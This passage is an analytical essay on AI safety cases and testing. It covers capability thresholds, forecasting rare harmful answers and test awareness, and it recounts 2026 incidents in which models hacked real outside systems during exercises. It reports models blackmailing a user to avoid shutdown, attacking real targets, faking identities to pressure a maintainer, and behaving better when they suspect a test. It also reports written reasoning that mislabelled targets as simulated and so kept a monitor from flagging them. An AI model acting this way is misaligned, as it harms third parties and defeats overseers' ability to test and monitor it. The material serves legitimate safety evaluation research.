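A more cautious way to use capability tests is to assume that a model has a dangerous ability unless the tests can exclude it. Under an inability argument, a developer instead treats the model as harmless until a test shows otherwise, so weak elicitation makes release easier. The cautious assumption removes that effect, but developers who adopt it will restrict some harmless models unnecessarily.

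Anthropic has also changed its method. In its first risk report under the third version of its safety policy, published in February 2026, it weighed its models' capabilities together with the measures it had taken to limit the danger. The current version of the policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on external review of these reports. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat the cyber inability template as one specialised example among many kinds of safety case. They argue that such a case needs continual updating, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it.

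Safety arguments that rely on safeguards also depend on unverified claims about those safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. It also revised a past risk rating for chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). A control argument written during those months would have relied on protection that was partly missing.

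### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Inability arguments have lasted longer for another danger, that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. Anthropic's February report concluded that this risk was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered almost uninformative because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the obvious possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

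Anthropic's next report, in August, compared the speed-up with a threshold of twice the pace of progress before AI began to accelerate it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company judged that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before. Its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. A saturated test cannot support an inability claim, because S is at the top of the scale and Y could be anywhere above it.

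METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it judged that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

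The central estimate is just below a doubling, but the interval extends well above it. A developer could have continued to report that it had not reached the threshold if it required evidence of a doubling, but not if it required evidence of staying below one. METR added that it might be overstating the acceleration, which could be limited to tasks that are easy to define and mark. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

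Staff surveys remained hard to interpret. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that employees with access to the best internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's overall progress had only about doubled. People may overestimate their own gains, and work that AI speeds up may have to wait for work it doesn't.

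In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold. It also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

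Acting on expected progress avoids a delay that matters more as research speeds up. If research moved twice as fast, the 11 weeks of METR's investigation would bring as much progress as 22 weeks used to. If the forecast is too high, the declaration is conservative and the company takes some unnecessary precautions. But the forecast can also be too low, as AISI's was for Zero Energy, and the company would then declare the next threshold too late.

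## AI behaviour in tests and in use

A model that can break into a company's network may never do so unless someone asks it to. When capability tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, the developer has to predict whether the model will use it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, separate the two questions. By scheming they mean secretly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They write the chance of an unacceptable outcome as

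P(the system can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes).

If a system could do serious harm by scheming, the developer needs either strong safeguards or evidence that the system will not scheme. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought the science was too immature for such evidence to be a core part of a safety case.

Harmful behaviour may be so rare that it appears only after millions of uses. Testers therefore try to provoke it sooner, much as engineers heat a cable in an oven to age it faster.

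| What AI testers do | Counterpart in materials testing | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Collect many more answers | Running a washing machine 16 times a day | The test prompts resemble those in use |
| Put the model in a provoking scenario, such as a threat to shut it down | Raising the temperature | The pressure brings out behaviour that could also occur without it |
| Switch off safeguards | Scraping the protective film off a metal | The model would behave the same way with its safeguards on |

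### Forecasting rare answers

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to answer billions. If none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of only about 3 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance for each prompt tested, then use the estimates to predict the highest chance among many more prompts.

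Estimating a chance of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each word.

They convert each prompt's chance, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If p(n) is the chance for the worst prompt expected among n prompts, the line means that

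−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c),

where C and c come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies the logarithm of p(n) by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
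| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produced a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72 per cent of cases. If this percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by more than three orders of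 magnitude on average.

The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so the method tends to err on the safe side. But it underestimates the danger too often to serve as an upper bound. A developer who needs a bound would have to add a margin, and the size of the largest misses suggests that the margin would have to be very large.

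Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that counted useful instructions in any wording as a success. The method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts 75 per cent of the time. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of background instructions. The average error was only 5 percentage points, although a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

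The risk of harm can also build up over many prompts, even if none is especially bad. If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton also worked on the same problem, studying importance sampling, in which testers choose inputs likely to produce the rare output and then correct the estimate for that choice. In October 2025 Joshua Kazdan and colleagues proposed another statistical fit for predicting success over many attempts, and a way to direct more of the testing to the hardest cases. These methods can reduce the testing needed or make the estimates more accurate, but they still require test inputs that represent real use.

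Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same collection, so they did not test what happens when use changes, for example when attackers adapt their prompts to the model. Their experiments also covered at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six. The line could bend in between, as the Arrhenius line did for EPDM rubber below 111 °C.

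### Does the test produce behaviour for the same reason?

Like an oven test, a scenario meant to provoke misbehaviour has to speed up the right mechanism. The model must misbehave for a reason that could also apply in normal use.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 dispute over tests for scheming. Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that the user planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers set out to produce blackmail, and whenever a model found a milder response, they changed the scenario to rule it out. In July an AISI report criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who run such tests replied that extreme scenarios help identify real dangers, even if they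 do not prove that a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

The experiment showed that the model could resort to blackmail without anyone asking it to. But how often it did so in a scenario that removed every other option is weak evidence of how often it would in an office, where it could email someone else. A test in which a model behaves well is even weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests offering a model a chance to misbehave unseen can reveal misalignment but never give robust evidence of alignment, because a sophisticated system might recognise the test.

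AISI has also tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part. A model that refuses the work has no opportunity to sabotage it, so its refusals should not count as passes.

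### When a model suspects a test

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Details of the test environment can also reveal that a model is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed-off environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, although AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

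Test awareness matters if it changes behaviour. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic told models to consider whether the scenario was a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the user in 55 per cent of runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs in which it stated that the scenario was a test. Anthropic did not assign runs to these two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

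Directly changing a model's awareness that it is being tested gives better evidence of whether that awareness affects its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning. Models that they had trained not to scheme took fewer covert actions when the reasoning mentioned a test, and more when it did not. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

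In these experiments, being aware of a test made models behave better, so a test would understate the danger. A hacking exercise may have the opposite effect, because a model that treats its targets as fake has less reason to hold back. The test would then overstate the danger, provided the model recognises real targets when it meets them.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it knows it is being tested. In its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model did not always put this awareness into words. In a separate post on simulated deployments, Anthropic says that the simulations never perfectly replicate real use and that its evidence cannot rule out subtler forms of awareness.

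### The break-ins of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. It later found a fourth. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment comparing what the models did with what they wrote.

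| Model | What happened | How the model described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | It broke into one outside system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name | A copy of the internet, until it stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
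| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered an outside system after failing to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 reviewed. At that rate, 1,000 random runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of including such a run. But the rate was low mainly because the circumstances were unusual. When Anthropic later simulated a hacking exercise that Mythos 5 could solve only by going outside its limits, the model took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. A forecast from ordinary prompts would have missed this unless the prompts had included a similar situation.

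Anthropic's earlier tests had given no such warning. Before release, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the later simulation, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 39 per cent, less than half that of Mythos 5. The earlier tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

The tests had also failed to guide a decision about training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in behaviour tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

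AISI found a similar incident on 28 July. It had deliberately given models internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, and that in August it was still unsure when the agent "understood it was taking real world action".

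The missing safeguards made these tests harsher than ordinary use. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents therefore overstate the risk from those products, but they show what the models may do if the safeguards fail.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic restarted its models from points in the original records after changing what they had just read.

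| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the target was real | It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, the same as without the evidence |
| Mythos 5 | A direct statement that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped in every replay, compared with 5.5 per cent without the statement |
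| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was real | It acted against the target in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23 per cent, mostly by reading data |

The models had done similar things for different reasons. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but a sign that it lacked permission did. Evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. A more realistic test would not necessarily have made either model more cautious.

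Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that in July Anthropic said the behaviour it most wanted to see was a model recognising a real target and stopping without a prompt. The internal research model had done this once. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

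AISI replayed its own incident in October. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the attack rate. When AISI asked the model separately, it often agreed that attacking would be harmful. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's replays of the same incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time.

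AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a direct statement stopped Mythos 5. The incidents and wording differed, but the position of the warning may also have mattered. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40 per cent when the model had taken three more steps. A warning inside a summary may have a similarly weak effect.

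A model's statements about what it would do were also a poor guide to its behaviour. Anthropic asked the internal research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 cases the answer was no, but in 210 of those the model then continued the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. A safety test based on such questions would have been non-conservative.

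### Are newer models safer, or better at spotting tests?

Anthropic has added simulations of the incidents to its standard tests. The table compares the hacking exercise with programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment it worked in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
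|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of the five models in one test and the best in the other. A model's low rate of misbehaviour in one scenario is therefore weak evidence that its rate will be low in another.

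In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back from real targets, although Mythos 5 had given the same reason when it attacked real ones. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use simulated websites and programs, and the company suspects that this biases its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

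During testing in July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In one of the new tests, Anthropic simulated part of that attack. None of its production models reproduced it, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. This control showed that the test could detect at least one kind of badly behaved model, which makes the production models' clean results more informative.

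The newer models' lower rates in the hacking exercise do not seem to result from recognising the test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the scenario was simulated, and less likely to take severely harmful actions when they did conclude this. But this comparison relies on what the models wrote, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

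A low rate of misbehaviour could still be misleading if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of scenarios and never misbehaves in those. An overall rate of 3 per cent would then mean that it misbehaves in 30 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be real. To rule this out, testers would need to examine separately the runs in which the model did not suspect a test, or make it less suspicious and see whether the rate rises.

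### Where the comparison with materials fails

A hot oven can change how rubber ages, but engineers can find the temperature at which the mechanism changes by testing at several temperatures, because rubber does not react to being in a test. An AI model, however, may react to any clue that it is in a test, including one the testers have not noticed. Making the scenario harsher may also make it less believable, which could give the model such a clue.

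Training a model on scenarios like those in its tests can also weaken the tests, because a good score may show only that the model has learned to handle those scenarios. Corrosion modellers have the same problem when they compare a model with the data they used to fit it, although fitting the model does not change how the copper corrodes. Anthropic partly addressed the problem by checking its newer models on scenarios it had kept out of training.

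The copper in a canister will be the same metal in 1,000 years, so a 20-year experiment on it remains relevant, but AI models can be replaced within months. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by September it was comparing Mythos 5 with a successor, Mythos 5.1. Each replacement may behave differently, and some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

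People also keep finding new uses for an AI model. Geologists can set bounds on how groundwater chemistry may change over thousands of years, but nobody has a comparable way to bound what users will ask, which tools they will connect or how attackers will adapt. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so one unexpected situation could cause many of them to fail at once.

### Where AI testers have the advantage

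Copies of an AI model are identical, unlike any two pieces of metal, so testers can start each run with an unused copy. This avoids the problem of the overloaded Comet specimen.

Researchers can also return to the moment before a failure, change one sentence and run it again hundreds of times. Engineers cannot restore a corroded pipe to its condition in year six and test it with different water. Anthropic used such replays to separate the effect of a target being real from the effect of lacking permission. However, a model usually supplied the simulated responses, and the record already contained the first model's earlier misconduct. Replays are therefore better for finding which clue changes a model's behaviour than for estimating how often the behaviour will occur in use.

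Testers can also examine a model's internal activity, though the tools for doing so are still unreliable. One Anthropic tool produces written descriptions of this activity, which may be partly invented. The descriptions showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which the internal research model said it would stop but continued, and in none of the answers where it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

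A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it can mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the reasoning described the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Developers can also compare predictions with real behaviour within weeks. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records from its own tests, training and internal use. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious as the four already known. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasting method to live use, where developers could measure how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour and update the forecast as the model's use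 changes.
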